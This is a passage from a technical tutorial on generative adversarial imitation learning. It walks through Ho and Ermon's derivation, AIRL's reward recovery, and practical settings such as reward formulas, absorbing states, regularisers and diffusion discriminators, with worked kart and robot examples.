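E_E[c] is the expert's expected cost, calculated from the recordings. The part in square brackets is the lowest cost any policy can achieve under c, with a bonus for randomness. Maximising the difference favours a cost function that is low for the expert and high for other policies.

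The minimum inside the brackets is a full reinforcement learning problem, and it has to be solved again whenever c changes. The classic algorithms guess a cost function, train a policy on it and compare that policy's runs with the expert's. They then raise the cost of whatever the policy does more often than the expert, lower the cost of whatever it does less often, and train again. Ho and Ermon object partly to the amount of computation this inner loop takes. They also point out that a cost function explains the expert's behaviour but doesn't specify how the learner should act, so an engineer who wants a driving policy still has to train one.

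### Leaving out the cost function

Ho and Ermon first allow every possible cost function, meaning any table with one number for each pair of state and action. This is flexible enough for any expert, but also flexible enough to fit the accidents of a few recordings. They therefore subtract a penalty ψ(c), called a *regulariser*, from the quantity to be maximised. The only requirement is that ψ is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. Write IRL_ψ for inverse reinforcement learning with this penalty, and RL for the ordinary kind that follows it. Their main proposition is

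RL(IRL_ψ(π_E)) = the policy π that minimises ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

Here π_E is the expert's policy, and ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. The left side describes the two-stage procedure. The right side, which contains no cost function, is a search for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, with some credit for randomness. The choice of ψ determines how closeness is measured.

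The function ψ* is the *convex conjugate* of ψ:

ψ*(x) = max over c of [ Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) − ψ(c) ].

If x is ρ_π − ρ_E, the sum is the learner's expected cost minus the expert's. So ψ* is the largest value, over all cost functions, of the learner's excess cost minus that function's penalty.

In the introduction's long bend example, the learner's table minus the expert's gives −10 at (centre, steer), 1 at (centre, straight) and 9 at (edge, straight). Suppose ψ is zero for cost functions whose entries are all between 0 and 1, and infinite for all others. The cost function that makes the learner's total cost exceed the expert's by the most assigns 1 to the two pairs that the learner visits more than the expert, and 0 to (centre, steer), so ψ* = 1 + 9 = 10. If the learner drove exactly like the expert, every difference would be zero and so would ψ*.

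### Why both routes lead to the same policy

The proof treats the problem as a contest over one quantity,

L(ρ, c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) c(s, a).

The learner's occupancy measure ρ should make L small, and the cost function c should make it large. Inverse reinforcement learning chooses c first, taking into account the best ρ in reply, while the direct method chooses ρ first, taking into account the worst c in reply. The order matters in many contests, but here both methods arrive at the same *saddle point*, where no change to ρ alone can lower L and no change to c alone can raise it. They do so because L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the valid occupancy measures form a bounded convex set.

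The entropy term prevents several policies from tying for the lowest L. Because −H is strictly convex in ρ, only one occupancy measure gives the lowest L for a given c, and each occupancy measure belongs to one policy.

The proof has to work with occupancy measures instead of policies. Averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their expected costs, because a different action now changes the states that follow. With occupancy measures, the expected cost is the sum of each state-action pair's cost times its weight. The valid measures are also easy to describe, because the total weight on each state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the weight flowing in from the pairs that lead to it. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, by Syed, Bowling and Schapire, had already used such a formulation for imitation, and Ho and Ermon took the one-to-one match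 between policies and occupancy measures from it.

The proposition applies when the sets of states and actions are finite and the form of the costs and policies is unrestricted. Like DAgger's theorem, it does not cover neural networks, so it identifies the goal of GAIL's training but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

### Exact matching and hand-picked features

The simplest penalty is a constant, which leaves the cost function unrestricted. Any difference between the two tables, however small, can then be multiplied by an arbitrarily large cost, so ψ* is infinite unless ρ_π and ρ_E are identical. The resulting policy therefore matches the expert exactly. The costs are *Lagrange multipliers*, the weights on violations of the constraints ρ_π(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a). Ho and Ermon conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is the dual form of a matching problem, because it solves for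 these multipliers while the direct method solves for the occupancy measure.

Exact matching is impractical with real recordings. One lap in the kart game gives about 1,000 images, a tiny fraction of those possible, so nearly every entry in the recorded table is zero. A learner that matched the table exactly could never enter a state the expert didn't visit on that lap. Exact matching would also require one constraint for every possible state-action pair.

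Earlier methods, known as *apprenticeship learning*, avoided this by restricting the cost function to combinations of a few *features* chosen by an engineer, such as distance from the centre of the road and sharpness of steering. In Ho and Ermon's framework, ψ is zero for these combinations and infinite for everything else. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used weighted sums of features, with the squares of the weights adding up to at most 1. This makes ψ* the straight-line distance between the learner's and the expert's expected feature totals. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire used non-negative weights that add up to 1, which makes ψ* the largest excess of the learner's expected total over the expert's on any single feature. If the learner exceeds the expert by 3 on distance from the centre and by 4 on sharpness of steering, ψ* is 5 with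 Abbeel and Ng's weights and 4 with Syed and Schapire's.

Abbeel and Ng showed that if the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, the learner performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward, even if the algorithm never identifies it. With poor features, a learner can match all the totals and still drive badly. If the only feature were position across the road, negative on the left and positive on the right, a kart weaving from edge to edge could have the same total as one that held the centre. Choosing features in advance remains difficult, as *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) points out.

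Restricting the costs makes large problems manageable. Earlier in 2016, Ho and Ermon worked with Jayesh Gupta on an algorithm that alternates between fitting such a cost and slightly changing the policy. It could train neural network policies with hundreds of inputs. GAIL keeps this alternation but removes the hand-picked features.

### The penalty behind GAIL

GAIL's regulariser allows any cost function that is negative everywhere:

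ψ_GA(c) = E_E[g(c(s, a))], where g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ).

The regularizer averages g, a function of the cost, over the expert's data, so state-action pairs that the expert never visited add nothing to it. g is lowest at a cost of −0.69, where it equals 1.39. It rises slowly as the cost becomes more negative, reaching 3.05 at −3, and rises without limit as the cost approaches zero. The regularizer therefore mainly penalises cost functions that assign the expert's behaviour costs too close to zero.

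The formula for g looks arbitrary, but it simplifies once it goes into the conjugate. For a single pair, the quantity to be maximised is

(ρ_π − ρ_E)c − ρ_E g(c) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − eᶜ).

Since c is negative, eᶜ lies between 0 and 1. Call it D, so that c = log D. Adding up all the pairs gives

ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))].

This is the usual training objective for a classifier, called the *discriminator*, that estimates the probability that a given state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. Finding the cost function that best distinguishes the learner from the expert therefore amounts to training this classifier, and the cost of a pair is the logarithm of the classifier's output.

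If the learner visits a pair with weight ρ_π and the expert with weight ρ_E, the best output for that pair is

D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E).

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) had proved the same formula for images in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a *generator* produces artificial examples while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator misclassifies. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the generator, and its state-action pairs take the place of the images. The labels are also reversed, since GAIL's discriminator outputs the probability that a pair came from the policy, while Goodfellow's outputs the probability that an example is real.

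GAIL also trains its generator differently from a GAN. In a GAN, the gradient passes directly from the discriminator to the generator and gives the direction in which to adjust each pixel. In GAIL, the states that follow an action depend on an environment with unknown dynamics, so no such gradient is available. The policy has to learn from costs by trial and error, which is why GAIL needs so many environment steps.

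With the best discriminator in place, the value of the game equals −log 4 plus twice the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two occupancy measures, once each has been scaled to add up to 1. For distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, this divergence is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m).

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 for distributions with no overlap, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains. Its square root is a true distance, according to *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018). Ho and Ermon leave out the two halves, so their D_JS is twice as large. GAIL's objective is then to find the policy that minimises

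D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π),

where λ ≥ 0 sets how much randomness counts.

As with the constant penalty, only the expert's exact occupancy measure minimises this objective when λ is zero. But an imperfect match now adds only a finite amount to the objective, at most 2 log 2 or about 1.39, so a learner that is partly right can improve gradually. Finite recordings are still a problem in principle, because a discriminator with unlimited flexibility could memorise the expert's 1,000 images and classify every other image as the learner's. GAIL therefore depends on the discriminator giving similar outputs for similar images.

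The algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that it separates these pairs better from the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy slightly, to reduce the expected total of log D over the rest of each run.

GAIL doesn't train anything to completion at any step, so it avoids the computationally heavy inner loop, but its theory is weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof makes two assumptions that GAIL and practical GANs don't meet: that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every update of the generator, and that the updates act directly on the generator's distribution.

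### Finding the way back without asking

A simplified version of the kart example has two states, on the track and off it. On the track, the learner can keep to it or slip off. Off the track, it can return or stay where it is. Each action always has its intended effect. The expert always keeps to the track, so the recordings contain only the state-action pair (on track, keep). The learner currently keeps to the track with probability 0.9 and, when off it, returns with probability 0.5.

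In the long run, the learner leaves the track as often as it returns, so 0.1 times the share of steps on the track equals 0.5 times the share off it. It therefore spends 5/6 of its steps on the track and 1/6 off it. The pair (on track, keep) makes up 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75 of all steps, and each of the other three pairs makes up 1/12.

The pair (on track, keep) makes up all of the expert's data and 0.75 of the learner's, so the ideal discriminator outputs 0.75/(0.75 + 1) = 3/7 for it. It outputs 1 for the other pairs because only the learner visits them, though a real network can only get close to 1. The cost, log D, is −0.85 for (on track, keep) and 0 for every other pair.

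Off the track, then, returning and staying cost the same. The discriminator alone gives the learner no reason to prefer either, and the recordings contain no example of returning. What separates the two actions is where they lead. Let V_on and V_off be the expected discounted cost from each state under the current policy. With γ = 0.9,

V_on = 0.9 × (−0.847 + 0.9 V_on) + 0.1 × 0.9 V_off

V_off = 0.5 × 0.9 V_on + 0.5 × 0.9 V_off.

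The solution is V_on = −6.55 and V_off = −5.36. The long-run cost is therefore 0.9 × −6.55 = −5.90 for returning and 0.9 × −5.36 = −4.83 for staying. Lower is better, so the policy update makes returning more likely. The same calculation on the track gives −6.75 for keeping and −4.83 for slipping.

(For simplicity, the discriminator here uses long-run shares without discounting. Discounting from a start on the track would change the learner's 0.75 to 0.77 and leave the preferences the same.)

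The table shows how the discriminator and the divergence change as the learner improves. The last column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, with the usual factor of 1/2 on each Kullback-Leibler term.

| Keeps to track | Returns when off | Share of (on track, keep) | D for that pair | Cost, log D | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | −0.85 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.81 | 0.075 |
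| 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.068 |
| 1 | any value, from a start on the track | 1 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |

With DAgger, the expert would have labelled the first off-track state "return", and one such label is enough in a world this small. Ho and Ermon note that GAIL has to find such actions by exploring at random.

The amount of exploration needed depends on how often the learner happens to try the right action. In 1,000 steps, the learner above returns to the track about 83 times, which is plenty to learn from. A learner that returned on only one in a hundred of its off-track steps would spend 10/11 of the run off the track and return about nine times in 1,000 steps. If getting back takes a long sequence of correct actions, a learner may never find that sequence by chance.

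GAIL also teaches the learner to recover from mistakes differently from how an expert would. After leaving the road, a careful driver might slow down and check for traffic before rejoining it, and DAgger's labels would include that caution. The recordings don't show it, so GAIL favours whatever returns the learner soonest to state-action pairs that look like the expert's.

The last row of the table shows that once the learner never slips, what it would do off the track doesn't affect the objective. Policies and occupancy measures match one-to-one only in the states a policy reaches, because the formula for recovering the policy, ρ(s, a) divided by the total for state s, becomes 0/0 in all the others. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the policy can recover if a gust of wind later pushes the car off the track.

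### Whether GAIL recovers the expert's reward

GAIL doesn't recover the expert's reward, even though it starts from a method for inferring costs and its discriminator acts as a cost function. When the two occupancy measures match, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every pair that the learner and expert visit. These pairs then all have the same cost, −0.69, which favours no action over any other. The theory doesn't fix the output for pairs that neither visits. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

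The entropy term reconciles this with the main proposition, in which a cost function leads to the expert-like policy. If λ is above zero, the policy earns a bonus for randomness, and the cost function has to differ between actions to stop it from becoming too random. The discriminator then settles slightly away from 1/2, by just enough to offset the bonus. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks, which removes the bonus.

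Before training converges, the discriminator contains information about the difference between the expert and the current learner. In the table, the cost of keeping to the track moves from −0.85 to −0.69 even though the expert's aims never change. Someone who saved a discriminator and used it to train a new driver on another track would be relying on a comparison with a learner that no longer exists. GAIL produces a policy for the environment in which the learner practised. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that Ho and Ermon deliberately avoid inferring a reward and do not analyse the one their method learns along the way.

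### Adversarial training that keeps the reward

An expert's reward can be more useful than a policy if the environment will change. For example, if the left branch of a junction closes, a policy of turning left there no longer works, but a reward for reaching the destination still applies.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way to preserve this information. They use the fact that the learner's own action probabilities are known, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn them. Its output for a run τ, now the probability that the run came from the expert, is

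D(τ) = p̃(τ) / (p̃(τ) + q(τ)).

The probability of the run under the learner's policy, q(τ), is known, so the discriminator learns only p̃(τ). p̃(τ) has the form exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c(τ) is the total cost of the run and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The discriminator's output still settles at 1/2 when the learner matches the expert, but p̃ is then the expert's distribution, and the cost c does not depend on the learner. Finn and colleagues proved that training this kind of GAN is equivalent to an existing algorithm for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

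Fu and colleagues tried the idea and found that judging whole runs made the estimates too noisy to learn much from. Their own method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), judges one step at a time:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)),

where s′ is the next state. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), or f plus a bonus for randomness. At the optimum, D is 1/2 and so exp f equals the expert's action probability. The function f then measures the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better it is than the value of the state it starts from.

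An advantage is still a poor reward to reuse in another environment, because it is higher for the left turn only where turning left is correct, as it was in the old environment. The underlying difficulty is *reward shaping*. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, for any function Φ of the state, doesn't change the best policy, because the additions cancel over a run except for a term that depends on the starting state. An expert observed in one environment would therefore behave identically under many different rewards, some of which lead to the wrong behaviour once the environment changes.

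AIRL deals with this by splitting f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h captures the shaping, and g, which depends only on the current state, is the reward to keep. Fu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, g equals the expert's true reward plus a constant.

The true reward must depend only on the state. The kart's reward probably also depends on the steering action, since a good driver steers smoothly. Adding the wheel's recent positions to the state might solve this. The environment must also be deterministic, so that an action in a given state always has the same result, and training must reach the global optimum, which AIRL does not guarantee.

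The remaining condition concerns how the states connect. Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them, and every pair of states must be linked. The reason becomes clear from comparing two state-only rewards, r and r′, that produce the same policy. In a deterministic environment, they must satisfy

r′(s) = r(s) − F(s) + γF(s′)

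for some function F and every possible next state s′. All the states that can follow s must therefore have the same F. On the two-state track, being on the track can lead to either state, so F is the same for both, and r′ differs from r only by a constant.

In an environment that can only alternate between states A and B, no state leads to both, so F can differ between them. With F(A) = 1, F(B) = 0 and γ = 0.9, lowering the reward in A by 1 and raising it in B by 0.9 doesn't affect behaviour, so no number of recordings could reveal the change. Gleave and Toyer give a less obvious example, a grid in which every move leads to a neighbouring square. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move leads to a square of the other colour, so squares of different colours are never linked. Adding an action that stays in place links all the squares.

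Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. About five years later, Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated-robot tasks or Atari games do. The proof also relies on an expert that takes every action at least occasionally, but the expert on the two-state track never slips. In this model, no finite reward would make slipping impossible, so the recordings put no limit on how bad it is to be off the track.

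The experiments support the theory, but not completely. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When Fu and colleagues changed how actions moved the agent between states, a policy trained on this reward was still optimal. A version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour.

They then trained a four-legged simulated robot, the ant, to run, and afterwards shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn the body and crawl on the hind legs, scoring 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, more than twice as high. The policy that GAIL had learned for the intact robot scored −59 and made no forward progress, but unlike the AIRL policy, it had no training on the damaged body. The result therefore shows the value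 of having a reward to retrain on, not how the two methods compare with equal training.

If the environment stays the same, AIRL's extra structure helps little. Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between GAIL and AIRL at plain imitation when AIRL's reward could depend on actions. Restricting the reward to states, as the proof of reward recovery requires, lowered AIRL's score on the half-cheetah task from 1,839 to 892 and lowered its scores on the other three tasks by much less.

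## Running GAIL: steps, settings and signs of failure

In practice, GAIL's discriminator never reaches the optimum that the theory assumes. The policy and the discriminator are both only partly trained, and errors in one disrupt the other's training. Most of the settings below are meant to keep the discriminator accurate enough to separate better attempts from worse ones, but not so accurate that it rates every attempt as equally bad.

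### One round of training

Ho and Ermon start with a random policy and a random discriminator, each a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. In each round, the program runs the policy, records the state-action pairs, and updates the discriminator with a single gradient step. It then scores every recorded pair with the updated discriminator and, for each action, adds up the discounted scores from that step to the end of the run. Finally, it makes actions with better totals more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one round.

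The limit matters because totals from a few rollouts are noisy, and one large step in the wrong direction can ruin a policy. Ho and Ermon use *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which restricts how far the action probabilities can move on average over the states in the rollouts. Many later implementations use *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which removes any benefit from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. Santana describes PPO as one of the most widely used algorithms for controlling robots and virtual characters.

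TRPO and PPO learn from fresh rollouts and then discard them. *Off-policy* algorithms keep old steps in a *replay buffer* and train on them many times, so they need fewer environment steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) adapts GAIL to off-policy training. Because the discriminator keeps changing, the method recomputes a step's reward each time it draws that step from the buffer. Its discriminator also compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies instead of the current one. Weighting each old step by its probability under the current policy would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate, and the method worked well without them.

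### Which label means "expert"

In Ho and Ermon's notation, D is the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner, and the policy minimises log D. Many later implementations label the expert 1 instead, so the policy maximises a reward that rises with D. Copying the discriminator's loss from one source and the reward from another may train the policy to look as unlike the expert as possible.

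It is easy to mismatch the discriminator's labels and the reward. Kostrikov and colleagues print an objective that labels the learner 1, but they pair it with the reward −log(1 − D), which only makes sense if the expert is labelled 1. A quick check is to compare average rewards after a few discriminator updates, when the demonstrations should score higher than fresh rollouts.

Let p be the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the expert. In Ho and Ermon's notation, p = 1 − D, so minimising their cost, log D, is the same as maximising the reward −log(1 − p).

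### Turning a probability into a reward

GAIL's reward formula is one of several in use. The table shows the reward for a pair that looks unlike the expert's (p = 0.1), one that the discriminator rates as equally likely to come from the expert or the learner (0.5), and one that looks like the expert's (0.9).

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − p) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | GAIL |
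| log p − log(1 − p) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | AIRL |
| log p | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Variant of GAIL |
| −ℓ × exp(ℓ), where ℓ = log p − log(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 | FAIRL |

AIRL's reward is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and equally negative where the reverse is true. FAIRL's reward penalises the most expert-like pairs, which looks backwards. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that it favours visiting each place slightly more often than the expert does. This is meant to make the learner spread out and then close in on the expert's behaviour from outside.

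In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues made the largest comparison of these formulas. They trained more than 500,000 agents with randomly drawn combinations of over 50 settings. The ten tasks included simulated walking robots and a five-fingered hand that opened doors, hammered nails and turned a pen. AIRL's reward did best when the demonstrations came from trained programs, and GAIL's did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. FAIRL's did much worse than the others, perhaps because its exponential term can become very large.

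Their explanation for the human tasks is that the learner could not match the demonstrations exactly, because people had stopped whenever they considered the job done, while the learner had to continue for 200 steps. GAIL's reward corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite when a match is impossible, whereas AIRL's corresponds to a divergence that becomes infinite if the learner does something the expert never does. The explanation is plausible, but two tasks are weak evidence for it.

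Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for a better formula. The model combined and rewrote existing formulas as code, and the researchers trained a policy with each candidate. They kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the demonstrations. The best formula from a search on one small video game beat the four formulas in the table on other games and on simulated robots. The older formulas come from established theory, but that theory is little help in predicting which of them trains most reliably.

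### How a reward can favour wasting time

Some rewards favour long or short runs regardless of what happens in them. Suppose the discriminator gives p = 0.8 to expert-like steps and 0.2 to all others. A robot arm has to touch a block, which ends the run. It can do so in 10 expert-like steps, or it can hover nearby for 100 steps that look nothing like the expert's. A walking robot's run lasts 100 steps unless the robot falls. It can walk like the expert throughout, or fall on the first step. The table gives the total undiscounted reward for each option.

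| Reward | Arm touches block | Arm hovers | Robot walks | Robot falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − p) | 16.1 | 22.3 | 160.9 | 0.2 |
| log p | −2.2 | −160.9 | −22.3 | −1.6 |
| log p − log(1 − p) | 13.9 | −138.6 | 138.6 | −1.4 |

With the always-positive reward, hovering earns more in total than doing the task, although each hovering step earns far less than an expert-like one. With the always-negative reward, the walking robot does best by falling at once. Both happen because the program adds nothing after a run ends, which is equivalent to giving a reward of zero at every later step. Ending a run is therefore worse than continuing it when every reward is positive, and better when every reward is negative.

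AIRL's reward works for both tasks here, but it can fail early in training, when the discriminator correctly classifies almost everything the learner does. If p is 0.2 at every step, a clumsy walk of 100 steps scores −138.6 and a fall on the first step scores −1.4. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners often end their runs early for this reason.

The bias remains even with a perfect discriminator. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert reaches a goal in two steps, while the learner makes the first move, goes back to the start and repeats that move before reaching the goal. With the best possible discriminator for that learner, GAIL's reward and γ = 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the expert's route earns 1.78.

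The bias can also make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must stay upright, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5. The learner therefore received a reward of 0.69 for each step it survived and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's return and did better than behavioural cloning. This makes a constant discriminator an easy baseline to run for any task in which a fall ends the episode.

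### Rewarding what happens after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to let the discriminator judge the end of a run as well. When a run reaches a terminal state, the program adds an *absorbing state* that leads only to itself. An extra input marks it, set to 1 there and to 0 in every ordinary state, and all its other inputs are 0. The program treats the demonstrations in the same way, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert's runs end like this. The return from the last ordinary step becomes

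R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a) + γ² r(s_a) + …,

where s_a is the absorbing state and r(s_a) is its learned reward.

The arm's expert finishes quickly, so the absorbing state is typical of the expert. If that state also has p = 0.8, and γ is 0.99, touching the block in 10 steps now earns a total of 161 under GAIL's reward, compared with 73 for hovering for 100 steps before touching it. The walking robot's expert never falls, so its absorbing state should have a low p. If p is 0.2, the always-negative reward gives a total of −161 for an immediate fall and −22 for walking indefinitely.

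The infinite sum has a simple formula, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much less stable when they used it. They got better results by storing the absorbing state's transitions in the replay buffer and learning their value. Their pseudocode adds the absorbing state only after a real terminal state, so a run that ends at a time limit doesn't get one.

On a simulated arm with 600 human demonstrations, GAIL's reward failed completely without the absorbing state, while the corrected method learned quickly. Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's reward did much better than the others on tasks with variable run lengths, but only without this correction. They concluded that the bias had driven much of the learning.

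*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the remedy turns a finite task into an infinite one and needs extra code around the environment. A simpler option is to give every run the same length. Chirra and colleagues used 1,000 steps for all their simulated robots. They didn't fix the length for the video games, because doing so made performance significantly worse.

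### Holding the discriminator back

A new learner behaves nothing like the expert, so the discriminator can soon become almost certain about every pair. GAIL's reward then barely differs between the learner's actions. If a poor action has p = 0.001 and a better one has p = 0.01, their rewards differ by only 0.009, compared with 2.3 under AIRL's formula.

*Regularisation* restrains the discriminator, usually to reduce overfitting to a small set of demonstrations and to keep the reward informative (Zhou, Li and colleagues, *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, 2026). The table shows the main options and the settings that worked best for Orsini and colleagues.

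| Regulariser | What it does | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Rescales the weights so that similar inputs get similar scores | Limit of 1 per layer (the only value tested) |
| Gradient penalty | Penalises unwanted slopes in the score between expert and learner data | Strength 1; target slope usually 1 |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network during training | 50% of inputs, 75% of hidden units |
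| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights at every update | Coefficient of 10, far above normal |
| Positive-unlabelled loss | Allows for expert-like behaviour in the learner's data | Assumed expert share of 0.7 |

In tests by Orsini and colleagues, spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse, which surprised the researchers because they had not seen dropout or weight decay used in earlier work on adversarial imitation. On the four easiest walking and running tasks, the learner did very well without a regulariser. Regularisation mattered more for the humanoid robot, the hand and the human demonstrations, where the positive-unlabelled loss did best. Chirra and colleagues still used gradient penalty by default in 2025.

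A low learning rate for the discriminator can partly replace a regulariser. Without a regulariser, the best rate for the discriminator was 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Someone who tests regularisers at a single learning rate may therefore be measuring the effect of the rate.

The ratio of discriminator updates to policy updates seems less important. Orsini and colleagues mostly used equal numbers, and doubling the number of discriminator updates helped slightly on the hand tasks. Another option is to pause the discriminator when it becomes too accurate, for instance when it correctly classifies more than 75% of the learner's pairs.

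These recommendations have two limits. Orsini and colleagues scored each setting by its average return throughout training, which favours settings that learn quickly over those that produce the best final policy. They also ranked the settings by the true reward, which someone who needs GAIL usually doesn't have.

### What the discriminator sees

Scaling the inputs can matter more than the choice of reward or learning algorithm. Orsini and colleagues found that shifting and rescaling each input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 greatly improved performance on some tasks and harmed it on others. Tasks also differed in whether it was better to calculate the original mean and standard deviation from the demonstrations or from the learner's own data. Input scaling is therefore one of the first settings to test on a new task.

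Giving the discriminator both states and actions usually worked best, but states alone did almost as well. On the door task with human demonstrations, states alone worked better. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the learner had to make the human's movements at a different speed, so its individual actions could not match the human's. Smaller discriminators also did better on human data, probably because human recordings contain more quirks that a larger discriminator can memorise.

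Recording methods can create quirks in the data. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) recorded people playing a table game through a robot and calculated each action from the change in position between frames. The recorded actions therefore follow almost exactly from the observations. A discriminator that sees velocities could use this match to recognise the expert without learning anything about the game. Sohm and colleagues hide the velocities when they train cloned policies on this data, and advise others to do the same or check that the match doesn't affect their method.

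### Old data, a cloned start and randomness

Old rollouts give the discriminator more examples of what the expert doesn't do. Orsini and colleagues got the best results with the largest buffers they tried. Mixing expert steps into the policy's training data helped very little. On the humanoid, even one expert step for every 256 of the policy's significantly hurt performance, perhaps because the discriminator had memorised the demonstrations and scored them too highly.

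Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably, but Orsini and colleagues found only a small gain in most tasks. The cloned policy started well but soon got worse, because its first updates relied on a discriminator and a *critic*, the network that estimates future reward, that were both still random. A natural fix is to train these networks for a while before changing the policy. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which applies adversarial training to language models, trains the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps.

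A cloned policy can also constrain the learner throughout training. Zhou and colleagues penalise the learner for moving away from a reference policy, which can be a cloned one. If the reference policy gives all actions equal probability, the penalty is equivalent to the usual entropy bonus for randomness, apart from a constant.

There is little evidence that the entropy bonus helps in GAIL. Ho and Ermon left it out of every task except Reacher, a simple arm task, where a weight of 0.001 gave a small but statistically significant improvement with four demonstrations.

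### Diffusion and flow-matching discriminators

Some newer methods replace the discriminator with a *diffusion model*, the kind of network used in many image generators. DRAIL, from 2024, adds random noise to a state-action pair, and the network predicts the noise twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "learner". A pair typical of the expert should give a smaller error with the expert label, and the difference between the errors determines p. If the error is 0.3 with the expert label and 0.8 with the learner label, p is 1/(1 + exp(0.3 − 0.8)), or 0.62.

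*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses *flow matching*, a related technique in which the network predicts the direction from random noise to real data. The table compares the paper's method, FA-OPD, with DRAIL and GAIL. It shows averages and standard deviations over four *seeds*, the numbers that fix each run's random choices.

| Task | GAIL | DRAIL | FA-OPD |
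|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot reaches a goal (success) | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |
| Maze (success) | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |
| Hand turns a cube (success) | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.28 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| Arm picks up a block (success) | 0.28 ± 0.33 | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.998 ± 0.002 |
| Hopper (return) | 2,922 ± 244 | 3,183 ± 85 | 3,359 ± 72 |
| Walker (return) | 1,698 ± 411 | 3,123 ± 764 | 4,164 ± 62 |

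DRAIL beat GAIL on five of the six tasks, which is reasonable evidence for the diffusion discriminator, although some of the differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. The table doesn't show how much of FA-OPD's gain comes from its discriminator, because the method's flow-matching model also suggests an expert-like action in each state the learner visits, and the learner trains towards that action. This resembles DAgger, except that the suggestions come from a model of the recordings and may be poor in states unlike any of them. On the block task, a moderate weight on these suggestions made learning faster and better, while a very large weight slowed it down.

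Wan and colleagues divide the errors by 0.1, which makes the difference between them ten times larger and so pushes p toward 0 or 1. In the example above, it would move p from 0.62 to 0.993. Their explanation is that the division keeps p away from 0 and 1, so anyone who copies this setting should check the discriminator's outputs before relying on it.

### Recognising a failed run

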